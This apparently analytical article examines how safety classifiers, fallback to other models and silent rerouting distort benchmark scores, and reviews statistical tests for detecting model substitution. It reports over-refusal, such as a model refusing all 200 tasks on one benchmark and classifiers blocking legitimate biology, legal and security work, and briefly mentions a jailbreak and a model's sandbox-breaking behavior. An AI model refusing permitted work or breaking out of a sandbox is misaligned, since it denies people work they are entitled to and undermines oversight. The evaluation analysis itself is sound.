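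The 85% reduction is an average over the requests people make in Anthropic's products, so it can't be used to adjust an old benchmark score. After the update, fallbacks might almost disappear on a test of everyday medical questions but remain as common as before on a test of virology or drug design. In September, Fable 5.1 still left most of LatchBio's TxBench-PP unanswered.

Even knowing the test date may not be enough to identify the system tested. In Anthropic's apps, the fallback at launch was "the most recent Claude Opus model", so a new Opus release could change Fable 5's blended score without any change to Fable 5 or its classifiers. The August post describes Opus 5 as the current fallback but doesn't give the date it replaced Opus 4.8. Some tests from before 7 August may therefore combine the old classifier with the new fallback. Developers who use the API choose their own fallback,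 so their results depend on that choice.

Anthropic's post gives no benchmark scores from before and after the update. A fair comparison would use the same questions, harness and fallback model both times, and record which questions the classifier flagged. Outsiders can no longer run the "before" test because they can't restore the June classifier, so they would need logs from a test that someone ran before the change.

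Two later announcements also describe fewer interventions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

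The September figure probably describes the same improvement as the August one, since the percentages are the same. In that case, Fable 5.2 would block about 9 biology requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked at launch, assuming customers asked similar questions. If the September reduction came on top of the August one, Fable 5.2 would block only 1 or 2. Neither estimate would apply to a benchmark of professional research tasks.

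### Trusted access for biologists

At launch, Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August, states that biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to Opus-class models for the time being. The company had enrolled only the first participants in a programme for using Mythos-class models. It later described its Life Sciences Verification Program as offering Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with "more permissive" safeguards for biology. These safeguards may still impose some restrictions, so a score from a vetted laboratory does not necessarily describe the model without safeguards.

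The cybersecurity safeguards could also affect biology results. Bioinformatics work often uses a command line, as Terminal-Bench does, and Fable 5's classifiers flagged about a fifth of Terminal-Bench trials. Even for a biologist with the biology restrictions lifted, the system might pass part of an analysis to Opus 4.8 if a command looked like an attack. An evaluator would have to record the category of each flag, as well as the total number of flags, to measure how often this happens.

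By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the life sciences programme. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives results for de novo binder design, creating new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The page gives no score for Fable 5.2, which would probably pass much of this work to Opus 5. It gives none for Opus 5 either, so an ordinary customer can't tell how well the public product designs proteins.

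The comparison is more informative for vetted users. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 beat the older Mythos 5.1 and came within 2.5 points of Mythos 5.2. A laboratory with permissive access to Opus 5.5 may therefore have most of Mythos 5.2's ability on this task.

The same page lists scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research at a command line. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. If every flagged attempt failed, the 0.7-point gap would mean the classifiers flagged about 1% of attempts. If the flagged attempts were typical tasks and went to a model as good as Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7%, the rate would be about 4%. The safeguards seem to have had little effect on this test, but a small gap on a general science benchmark is weak evidence of their effect on protein design or virology.

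### How OpenAI handles biology requests

OpenAI's safeguards are less likely to mix two models' answers in a biology score. According to an OpenAI help page, some biology requests to GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, the company's coding tool, get additional safety checks. The system delays the response while it runs an automated check, then either continues or withholds the answer. Codex users may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says this safeguard will not switch models silently.

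When a benchmark run triggers these checks, an evaluator who counts blocked answers as wrong will therefore usually get a refusals-as-failures score. If the evaluator instead sends blocked requests to Luna and reports the combined result under the name of the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the score is blended. Evaluators have a similar choice with Fable 5 through the API, but Anthropic's apps normally switch models automatically.

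The delays can also affect scores. If an account sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request it sends to Sol or to another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, even on unrelated subjects. An evaluator who runs a virology test and then a timed coding test from the same account could record timeouts on the coding tasks. Using separate accounts, or running the virology test last, would reduce this risk.

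OpenAI also offers vetted institutions a version with fewer restrictions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Published biology scores, like OpenAI's cyber scores, therefore need to be labeled with the access level tested. The outside biology tests of GPT-6 Astra that ran with the production classifiers off don't show what an ordinary API customer would get.

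## How independent evaluators scored a model that falls back to another

Anthropic could test Mythos 5 when it wanted a score that Fable 5's classifiers hadn't affected. Most organisations that rank models for the public could test only Fable 5, whose classifiers interrupted between 2% and 100% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. In June 2026, each evaluator had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count for Fable 5, count against it, or be left out, and some published no score.

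### Credit for whatever the customer receives

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch, at maximum effort and with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It counted correct answers from either model toward the product's score. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with 64.9. The closest model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about 5 points behind. Opus 4.8 was 3.5 points behind Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

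Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. It did so on 9% of tasks in both Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' knowledge test. On GDPval-AA, the firm's test of professional work, it fell back on only 2% of tasks, so its rating of 1932 there mostly reflects its own output.

Fable 5's first place on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't depend much on crediting both models. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above the next-best model, Opus 4.8. If Artificial Analysis had counted the flagged 9% of questions as failures, Fable 5 would have lost credit only for those that Opus 4.8 got right. It would still have led unless Opus 4.8 had answered more than about three-quarters of the flagged questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 got less than half of the whole exam right.

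First place on the index is less secure, because the index includes GPQA. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures on GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score fell by almost 38 points. If the same happened in Artificial Analysis's test and the ten benchmarks had equal weight, Fable 5's index score would drop 3.8 points from GPQA alone and probably another 0.4 from Humanity's Last Exam. That would put it just below Opus 4.8 and roughly level with GPT-5.5. This is a rough estimate, since the real weights may differ, but it suggests that the lead over GPT-5.5 came largely from letting Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions.

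There is still a good case for including the fallback in the score. Customers of Anthropic's apps get Opus 4.8's answer when a classifier flags their question, so a score that left those answers out would understate the performance of the product they bought. Artificial Analysis also included the fallback in its costs, so the score and the cost apply to the same system. Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,200 to run, more than for any other model Artificial Analysis had evaluated.

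Developers who use the API have to turn this service on themselves. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* recommends enabling a fallback because a refusal partway through an analysis loses the work already done. In a typical interrupted attempt, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens of output before the refusal. In 40% of the interrupted attempts, it had opened a file in .h5ad, a common format for single-cell biology data.

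The obvious objection to these scores is that they credit Fable 5 with an older model's knowledge. Anthropic's rules did prevent evaluators from inflating the scores by sending the hardest questions to a stronger model of their choice. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect listed Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, and only a safety classifier could trigger it. Artificial Analysis also published the fallback rates and labelled the result "Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback" on its product page.

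Disclosure addresses the complaint about credit reasonably well, but it doesn't help a buyer whose work is nothing like the average. A chemist who relied on the 64.9 would be using a score that came mostly from Fable 5's answers, even though Opus 4.8 would handle most of the chemist's work.

### Counting the second model's answers as failures

Vals AI first ran Fable 5 without a fallback and got so many refusals that it added Opus 4.8 as one. The benchmarks most affected, according to Vals AI, were Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam) and MMMU (questions that combine text and images). It then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

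Counting refusals as failures, instead of letting another model answer, barely changed Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful work. Fable 5 scored 75.15% with fallback, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives 74.92% without it. Opus 4.8 scored about 5 points below the fallback figure, so Fable 5 stayed ahead of it under either rule. On GPQA Diamond, however, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

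Those results are compatible only if the index gives GPQA Diamond almost no weight. A drop of 37.6 points on one benchmark would lower an index by 0.23 points if that benchmark had 0.6% of the weight, so GPQA Diamond is probably not in the index at all. The index shows that refusals hardly matter for the kinds of work Vals AI included, but a buyer can't conclude from it that they hardly matter for other work.

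In September, Vals AI published four pairs for Fable 5.1 besides the one for SRE Bench, with the same two Opus models as fallbacks.

| Test | Blended score | Assisted tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, and a case file can easily concern drugs or computer intrusions, which may explain why the legal scores fell even though law isn't a restricted subject. The effect is small in absolute terms. On Harvey's benchmark, the drop was equivalent to one task in 120, but Fable 5.1 succeeded so rarely that it lost an eighth of its score.

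Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more informative because Vals AI also gives the number of assisted tasks, 23 out of 267. The scores correspond to 227 successes with fallback and 211 without. The Opus models helped complete 16 of the 23 assisted tasks, or 70%, while Fable 5.1 completed 211 of the other 244, or 86%. Anthropic's June totals for Fable 5 suggested a similar gap, but Anthropic didn't publish the counts needed to measure it directly. Vals AI's gap could be partly chance, since only 23 tasks were assisted, and those tasks may have been harder.

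Using a different evaluator can change the score as much as using a different counting rule. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, also with fallback to the two Opus models. That is 6.4 points above Vals AI's blended score, while counting assisted tasks as failures lowers Vals AI's score by 6.0 points. Artificial Analysis's blended score is therefore more than 12 points above Vals AI's stricter one, though both firms tested the same product on a benchmark of the same name.

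Counting assisted tasks as failures spares evaluators from guessing what Fable 5 would have done, because they only need to check whether it produced the answer itself.

But counting refusals as wrong answers put Fable 5 in 94th place on GPQA Diamond, below many models that are much weaker at science. The rule is even harsher on long tasks, where one flagged step can fail a task that Fable 5 had nearly finished. Vals AI reduced the problem by publishing both GPQA Diamond scores, 55.56% and 93.18%. The lower score is useful beside the higher one, but would be badly misleading as the only entry on a leaderboard.

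### Setting the switched tasks aside

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can complete real professional projects. More than 250 experts helped build it from work they had already done, which had often taken days or weeks. One suggested task is to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which involves tracking, cutting out and colour matching. The agent works on a virtual machine with the necessary software, and a program checks the result against the expert's reference or a set of criteria. The full collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and 150 of the tasks are public.

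The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and separated the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 did alone, from the switched tasks, in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 22.8% on the untouched tasks and 17.6% on the switched ones, with a composite pass rate of 22.0%. It also reports a refusal rate of about 35%.

These numbers can't all describe the same run. With 35% of tasks switched, the composite should be 21.0%:

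0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%

A result of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of the tasks switched. Allowing for rounding, the share could be between 13% and 17%, which is still less than half the reported rate.

On the untouched tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If each model attempted each task once, each percentage must correspond to a whole number of passes out of the same total. The only total up to 152 that fits all three scores is 101, with 24 passes for GPT-5.5, 23 for Fable 5 and 16 for Opus 4.8.

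The limit of 152 comes from *Tev* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, which describes the official leaderboard as having 152 tasks with one run each. That limit would leave 51 switched tasks. Nine passes out of 51 is 17.6%, as reported, and 51 out of 152 is 33.6%, which someone could reasonably round to "about 35%".

Fable 5's composite score of 22.0% doesn't match the split results. Its 23 untouched passes and 9 switched ones make 32 out of 152, or 21.1%. No whole number of passes out of 152 gives 22.0%, or GPT-5.5's composite of 24.0%. Both scores do fit 150 tasks, the size of the public set in the paper, with 33 passes for Fable 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. The composite scores and the split most likely come from slightly different task lists or runs. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* mentions that the benchmark also has separate scores with and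 without tasks that need licensed software, so more than one list was in use.

The table compares Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 under each rule. The last row is the rough estimate for Artificial Analysis's index.

| Test and rule | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, untouched tasks only | 23 of 101 (22.8%) | 24 of 101 (23.8%) |
| Agents' Last Exam, blended | 22.0% | 24.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, switched tasks as failures | 23 of 152 (15.1%) | About 24% |
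| Artificial Analysis index, blended | 64.9 | About 60 |
| Artificial Analysis index, refusals as failures (estimate) | About 61 | About 60 |

On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 leads under every counting rule, but its lead ranges from a single task, which is practically a tie, to about 9 percentage points. On the index, Fable 5 has a clear lead that nearly disappears when refusals count as failures. So in these results, which model leads depends mostly on the test, and the counting rule determines whether the lead is large enough to matter.

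Counting switched tasks as failures could also put Fable 5 below its own fallback, Opus 4.8. On the tasks that weren't switched, Fable 5 passed 23 and Opus 4.8 passed 16. The two models together passed 9 of the 51 switched tasks. If Opus 4.8 would have passed 9 of those by itself, its total would be 25, while Fable 5's would stay at 23.

The tasks untouched by the fallback are the best measure of Fable 5 itself, and the evaluators scored its rivals on the same tasks. But the sample is small. Fable 5's seven-task lead over Opus 4.8 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the article's description of Fable 5 as "well ahead" is too strong.

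Removing the switched tasks could also have made the test easier or harder. GPT-5.5's composite and untouched scores imply that it passed about 12 of the roughly 50 switched tasks, or about 24%, the same as its pass rate on the untouched ones. The switched tasks were therefore probably no harder overall for a capable model without Fable 5's classifiers, though they covered different subjects. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together passed 9 of them, about three fewer than GPT-5.5. The safeguards may have caused the difference, but a gap this small could also be luck.

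The benchmark has continued to change. Snorkel AI, which helped fund it, lists 122 public tasks in version 1.1, so a later score for Fable 5 or its successors can't be compared directly with the June results.

### When there is no score to publish

Some evaluators never got as far as choosing a counting rule. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. That is a problem for evaluators with secret test questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several withheld theirs.

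The best-known case is the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. These tests require a model to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle, so they only work if the model hasn't seen the puzzles before. ARC Prize therefore requires every provider it tests to agree to retain no data. It calls the questions it uses for commercial models "semi-private" because it has to send them to companies' servers, and some could leak over the years. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

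This left readers with only the developer's claims when they most wanted an independent score. But the foundation can't check what happens to its questions on another company's servers, and if they leaked, every later score on that set would be suspect, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Avoiding that risk is worth a few weeks without one model's score, even though 30 days is a short time to keep a prompt and keeping it is not the same as training on it.

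ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. Its *Results* lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize later added Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The policy still requires zero retention, so Anthropic presumably agreed to an exception.

The table lists 9 June beside Fable 5's scores. That must be the release date, because the foundation was still declining to test the model after that day. The table therefore doesn't show which version of the safeguards was in place when the model was tested. This probably matters little, since there is no obvious reason coloured-grid puzzles would trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier.

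On ProgramBench, the evaluators could send the questions, but Fable 5 answered none of them. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, a post on a site for software developers, blames a coarse safety filter that also blocks legitimate work on compiled programs. The post also says Fable 5 still ranked first overall on ProgramBench.

That ranking can't have come from Fable 5's answers, because there were none. A first place makes more sense if Mythos 5's score was listed under Fable 5's name, although the post is weak evidence that the ranking existed in that form.

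Readers would have learned more from a blank score, with a note that the product refused all 200 tasks, than from a ranking. The blank score would also have been easy to update. In Anthropic's later runs with teams of agents on the same benchmark, the fallback model wrote under 1% of the turns, so by then a score under the Fable name could be evidence of that model's own performance.

ARC Prize tests some models on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, one that is the same for every company and one that uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. It publishes the scores separately because they measure different things. An evaluator could report fallback in the same way, with one row for the product as sold and another for only the tasks on which the model did not fall back to another.

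### How the scores changed after June

Most of these June scores are for a product that was on sale for three days. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic released the model again on 1 July after addressing the problem.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on the company's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the new release scored 54.8%, which is the average of its scores on the test's two parts.

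| Part of APEX-SWE | First release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |

The original score, inferred from the averages, was 65.5%, so the product lost 10.7 points between June and July. Nearly all the loss was in observability, or finding faults from the logs and measurements of a running system. Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards, but also suggests that the re-release performs poorly at diagnosis.

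The second description could give the wrong impression. Investigating a break-in also involves reading logs to find out what went wrong, so a stricter cybersecurity classifier could easily flag this work even if the model's ability hadn't changed. To account for the whole drop, the new safeguards would have had to turn about 28% of the previously successful attempts into failures. A weaker model would probably have done worse on both tests, but the score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of general professional work, barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

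Even after the drop, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points on APEX-SWE, so readers could not tell from the ranking that the product had changed.

Artificial Analysis's index is harder to follow because both the index and the product changed. The July scores in the table below come from DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The last two rows come from later Artificial Analysis pages, the first of which is *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*.

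| When | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 64.9 | – | – | – |
| July | 60 | – | 61 | 59 |
| 1 September | 62 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Later comparison page | – | 53 | 51 | – |
| Later product page | – | 50 | – | – |

Between July and September, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained 2 points on the index. The three have different safeguards, so a change to the index explains the gains much better than a change in routing. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier had no visible separate effect, though rounding could hide a shift of up to a point.

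The later drops also look like revisions to the index, because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fell by nearly the same amount, from 66 to 53 and from 63 to 51. When Fable 5.1's score reached 50, its Artificial Analysis product page listed an average cost of $10.85 per task, compared with the $3.76 the firm reported in September. The tasks had probably changed a lot.

We can't tell from these scores what caused the 4.9-point fall from June to July. By July, the index had gone from ten benchmarks to nine, and Fable 5 had also come back with stricter safeguards. None of the other models in the table has a June score. Scores for GPT-5.5 from both months would have helped separate the two causes, because Anthropic's changes didn't affect it.

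GDPval-AA is an easier case. Fable 5.1 was 130 points ahead of Fable 5 on version 2 of the test, although its September rating of 1,853 was lower than the 1,932 Fable 5 received in June on the old version. Fable 5's rating on version 2 was therefore about 1,723, more than 200 points below its June rating.

The Humanity's Last Exam result is the hardest to interpret. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5's score as 53% in June and 55.5% in September, using the same names for the exam and the model. The rise could have come from a change in how the firm graded the answers, a new run, or a change in which model wrote the answers.

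Routing could explain the whole rise of 2.5 points, but this is unlikely. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in June. Even if Fable 5 later answered all of those itself, it would have had to score about 28 points higher on them than Opus 4.8 did to produce the whole rise. On the questions that Fable 5 answered itself in June, its lead over Opus 4.8 was probably about 8 points. A 28-point lead isn't impossible, especially if Opus 4.8 had also refused some of the flagged questions.

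Fable 5's score on AA-Omniscience also rose, from 40 in June to probably about 43 in September. Artificial Analysis reported in September that Fable 5 got 65.4% of the questions right and gave a wrong answer to 63.6% of the rest, which gives a score of about 43 if the test subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The test probably does score answers this way, because the same calculation also gives about 43 for Fable 5.1, and the firm describes the two models as level.

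Both tests had a 9% fallback rate in June, which is consistent with a routing change having raised their scores. But both also rely on judging short written answers, so a new grader could have raised the scores instead. An updated Humanity's Last Exam score for Opus 4.8 would help distinguish these explanations, but the September post doesn't include one. Opus 4.8 does not share Fable 5's broad biology classifiers, so a similar rise in its score would point to the grader.

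For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's default fallback, which sent flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the index. The firm's June figure was about twice as high, but it measured the share of tasks, so the two aren't comparable. At maximum effort, the whole run used 143.7 million output tokens, nearly 6 million of them from the fallback models. Those tokens could have come from a few long coding tasks or thousands of short science answers, which would affect the score very differently.

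The June label included the name of the fallback model, but the later label for Fable 5.1 is "Default Fallback", which can refer to a different model if Anthropic changes the default.

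## Finding out which model answered in a production system

Evaluators who tested Fable 5 knew in advance that another model might answer some of their requests. In February 2026, some customers of OpenAI's Codex learned from their own logs that this could happen to their requests too.

### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level of cyber capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's post *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated them. The post didn't mention that a different model might answer.

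A week later, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted the result on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A log entry from 20:41 UTC on 12 February, for a completed response, listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The user later wrote that the problem had come back even after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

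The log entry is much better evidence than the slowdown. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and wondered whether heavy demand was the cause. A slow answer could therefore have come from the model the customer requested.

OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety* attributes the rerouting to classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in this area. GPT-5.2 was the general model, so GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% score on CVE-Bench doesn't directly measure the performance rerouted customers received. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers could also flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security.

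OpenAI described the extent only as "a very small portion of traffic" and gave no count of requests or accounts. At the time, it ran some of these checks on whole accounts, but it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Customers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by verifying their identity.

The effect of rerouting on a benchmark score depends heavily on whether the checks apply to requests or accounts. Suppose OpenAI reroutes 1% of traffic. If that is 1% of every customer's requests, a typical run gets about 1% of its answers from GPT-5.2, which can change the score by at most about a point. If OpenAI instead reroutes every request from 1% of accounts, 99 evaluators in 100 measure GPT-5.3-Codex and one measures GPT-5.2 throughout, even on tasks unrelated to security. Evaluators who run hacking tests are more likely than most to have their accounts rerouted.

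OpenAI wrote that its API logs showed which model had responded. A test version of the Codex command-line tool also displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised the same for its other clients within days. Until then, users of those clients could have missed the switch. An evaluator could separate the two models' answers afterwards only if they had saved the model name with each response. Repeating the run also became harder. According to the title of a later forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

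OpenAI's later products handle suspicious requests differently. The extra safety checks on GPT-5.6 delay or withhold an answer, and OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models "through this control". The promise doesn't cover switches for other reasons, such as an outage. Account-level checks also remain, and OpenAI planned to let activity in Codex trigger them in ChatGPT and vice versa.

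When OpenAI withdraws API access to its specialised cyber models, the block apparently lasts up to seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. This could disrupt an evaluator's schedule, but an error message in the log is easier to deal with than a plausible answer from the wrong model.

### A safeguard that doesn't change the model's name

Codex users could identify the substitute from one line of a log. The same check would not have revealed Fable 5's original hidden safeguard on frontier AI development, because Fable 5 still wrote the answers. Anthropic planned to weaken those answers by methods such as altering the user's request or steering the model, which means adjusting its internal activity as it generates an answer. Anthropic replaced this safeguard with visible fallback within days.

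Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks on building systems to train language models. Without safeguards, Fable 5 would solve 30 of them, including 12 of the 20 that a classifier flags. With the hidden safeguard, it would solve only 4 of those 20, while Opus 4.8 would solve 8.

| | Hidden limit | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Answers logged under Fable 5's name | 50 | 30 |
| Correct answers from Fable 5 | 22 | 18 |
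| Correct answers from Opus 4.8 | – | 8 |
| Blended score | 44% | 52% |
| Refusals-as-failures score | 44% | 36% |
| Answered-only score | 44% | 60% |

With visible fallback, the evaluator can tell that 20 answers came from another model and that the underlying model's score must be between 36% and 76%. With the hidden limit, the log contains no flags, so all three scores are the same. The evaluator would calculate a flag rate of zero and conclude that the underlying model's score was exactly 44%, when it is actually 60%.

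A benchmark about training language models could consist largely of requests that trigger the safeguard, even though Anthropic estimates that the safeguard affects very little traffic overall. Rerunning the benchmark wouldn't help identify the affected answers, since the safeguard would probably limit the same tasks each time.

The most reliable check would be to compare the product with the same weights running without the safeguard, but few outsiders can do this. An evaluator could also test whether the product does unexpectedly worse on AI development than on similar engineering work. But a model can be worse at one kind of programming for many reasons, so a gap would only justify further investigation.

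### Outages and automatic routers

Outages can also change which system answers. On 20 July 2026, GitHub began investigating problems with GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot, its coding assistant, at 16:03 UTC. According to GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), an outside provider was returning errors, and GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic to limit the disruption. Some requests still failed more than an hour after the incident began. GitHub closed the incident at 18:37.

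GitHub didn't say where it rerouted the traffic. The requests may have gone to another server running GPT-5.3-Codex or to a different model, and an evaluator would need the model name in each response to find out. GitHub also advised customers to choose a different model during the outage, so an evaluator who did so halfway through a run would have deliberately mixed models.

An outage affects whichever tasks are running at the time. If a benchmark groups its questions by subject, two and a half hours of rerouting could affect every database question and no others, and the results might seem to show a weakness in databases. Running the tasks in random order would spread the effect over all subjects.

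Some products route requests between models even during normal operation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic router to send requests to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The results of testing ChatGPT with the router on depended on how the router assigned requests as well as on the models' abilities.

However, a router may mix models very little. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, Kumar and Saminathan (2026) tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks from four benchmarks. Three sent all or nearly all tasks to the same tier of model. Always choosing the middle tier matched the scores of the most successful router, Aurelio, exactly on three benchmarks and came within 0.3 percentage points on the fourth. Aurelio's scores were therefore practically those of its middle-tier models.

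Kumar and Saminathan chose some of the settings, including the three example phrases that Aurelio used to recognise each tier, so other configurations might behave differently. Their results still show why an evaluator should publish the share of tasks that each model or tier received. They also recommend comparing a router with one that assigns tasks in the same shares regardless of the question. If both do equally well, the router's success comes from its mixture of models, and there is no evidence that it sends the right tasks to each one.

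The best router can also depend on the benchmark. On RouterBench, Aurelio succeeded on 68.3% of tasks and LiteLLM's router on 30.0%. On BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, LiteLLM's router was slightly ahead, at 83.3% to Aurelio's 81.1%, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Testing an API by its answers

The provider supplies the model name in an API response, so an evaluator may not want to trust it if the provider is a reseller that could profit from using a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version of the advertised model, a version with extra training, and a model from a different family. A provider may also substitute a model by accident.

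Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare the API's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The tests use many answers to the same prompts, because models choose words partly at random and two different models can write the same sentence.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then combine three averages:

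distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the three similarities should be equal apart from chance, and the distance about zero. Suppose answers within each group match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different groups match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether this could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the API's answers differ from the trusted model's.

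In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue short Wikipedia passages and compared the original models with altered versions, such as ones with compressed weights or a hidden watermark in the text. With an average of 10 answers for each of 25 prompts, their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four.

In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them and cost under $1 per endpoint. At the 5% level used in the simulations, one or two false alarms would be normal if all 31 endpoints served the advertised model, so chance is very unlikely to explain all 11.

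Compression, a watermark or a software bug can also change the answers, so a flag doesn't prove that a provider replaced the model. Gao and colleagues found that some endpoints differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have.

The test also works less well on related models. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of different models, the test detected every difference except within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75% for some pairs. This is a problem for detecting fallback, because the substitute often comes from the same company as the named model and may resemble it.

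Zhu and colleagues developed another method, which uses the probabilities that a trusted model assigns to possible words. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester ranks an answer from the API against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The tester needs the model's internal probabilities, so an outsider cannot use the method on Fable 5, whose weights are not public.

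### Newer tests and partial substitution

Substitution is harder to detect when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, which is the case *API-TAIL* (2026) considers. Honest providers may use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A test that allows for these differences can miss a small substitution. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, rival tests that allowed for the same settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

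*API-TAIL* distinguishes a change of settings from partial substitution by measuring how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the named model. A change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers together, while partial substitution should add a group of unusually unlikely ones. The evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints that served the model they named. Like Zhu and colleagues' method, it suits open models, for which the tester can calculate how likely each answer is.

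*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often its test confuses a change of settings with a change of model.

| What changed | How often the test raised a flag |
|---|---|
| Small change in temperature | 8% |
| Large increase in temperature | 30% |
| Temperature set to zero | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 61% |
| The underlying model | 78% |

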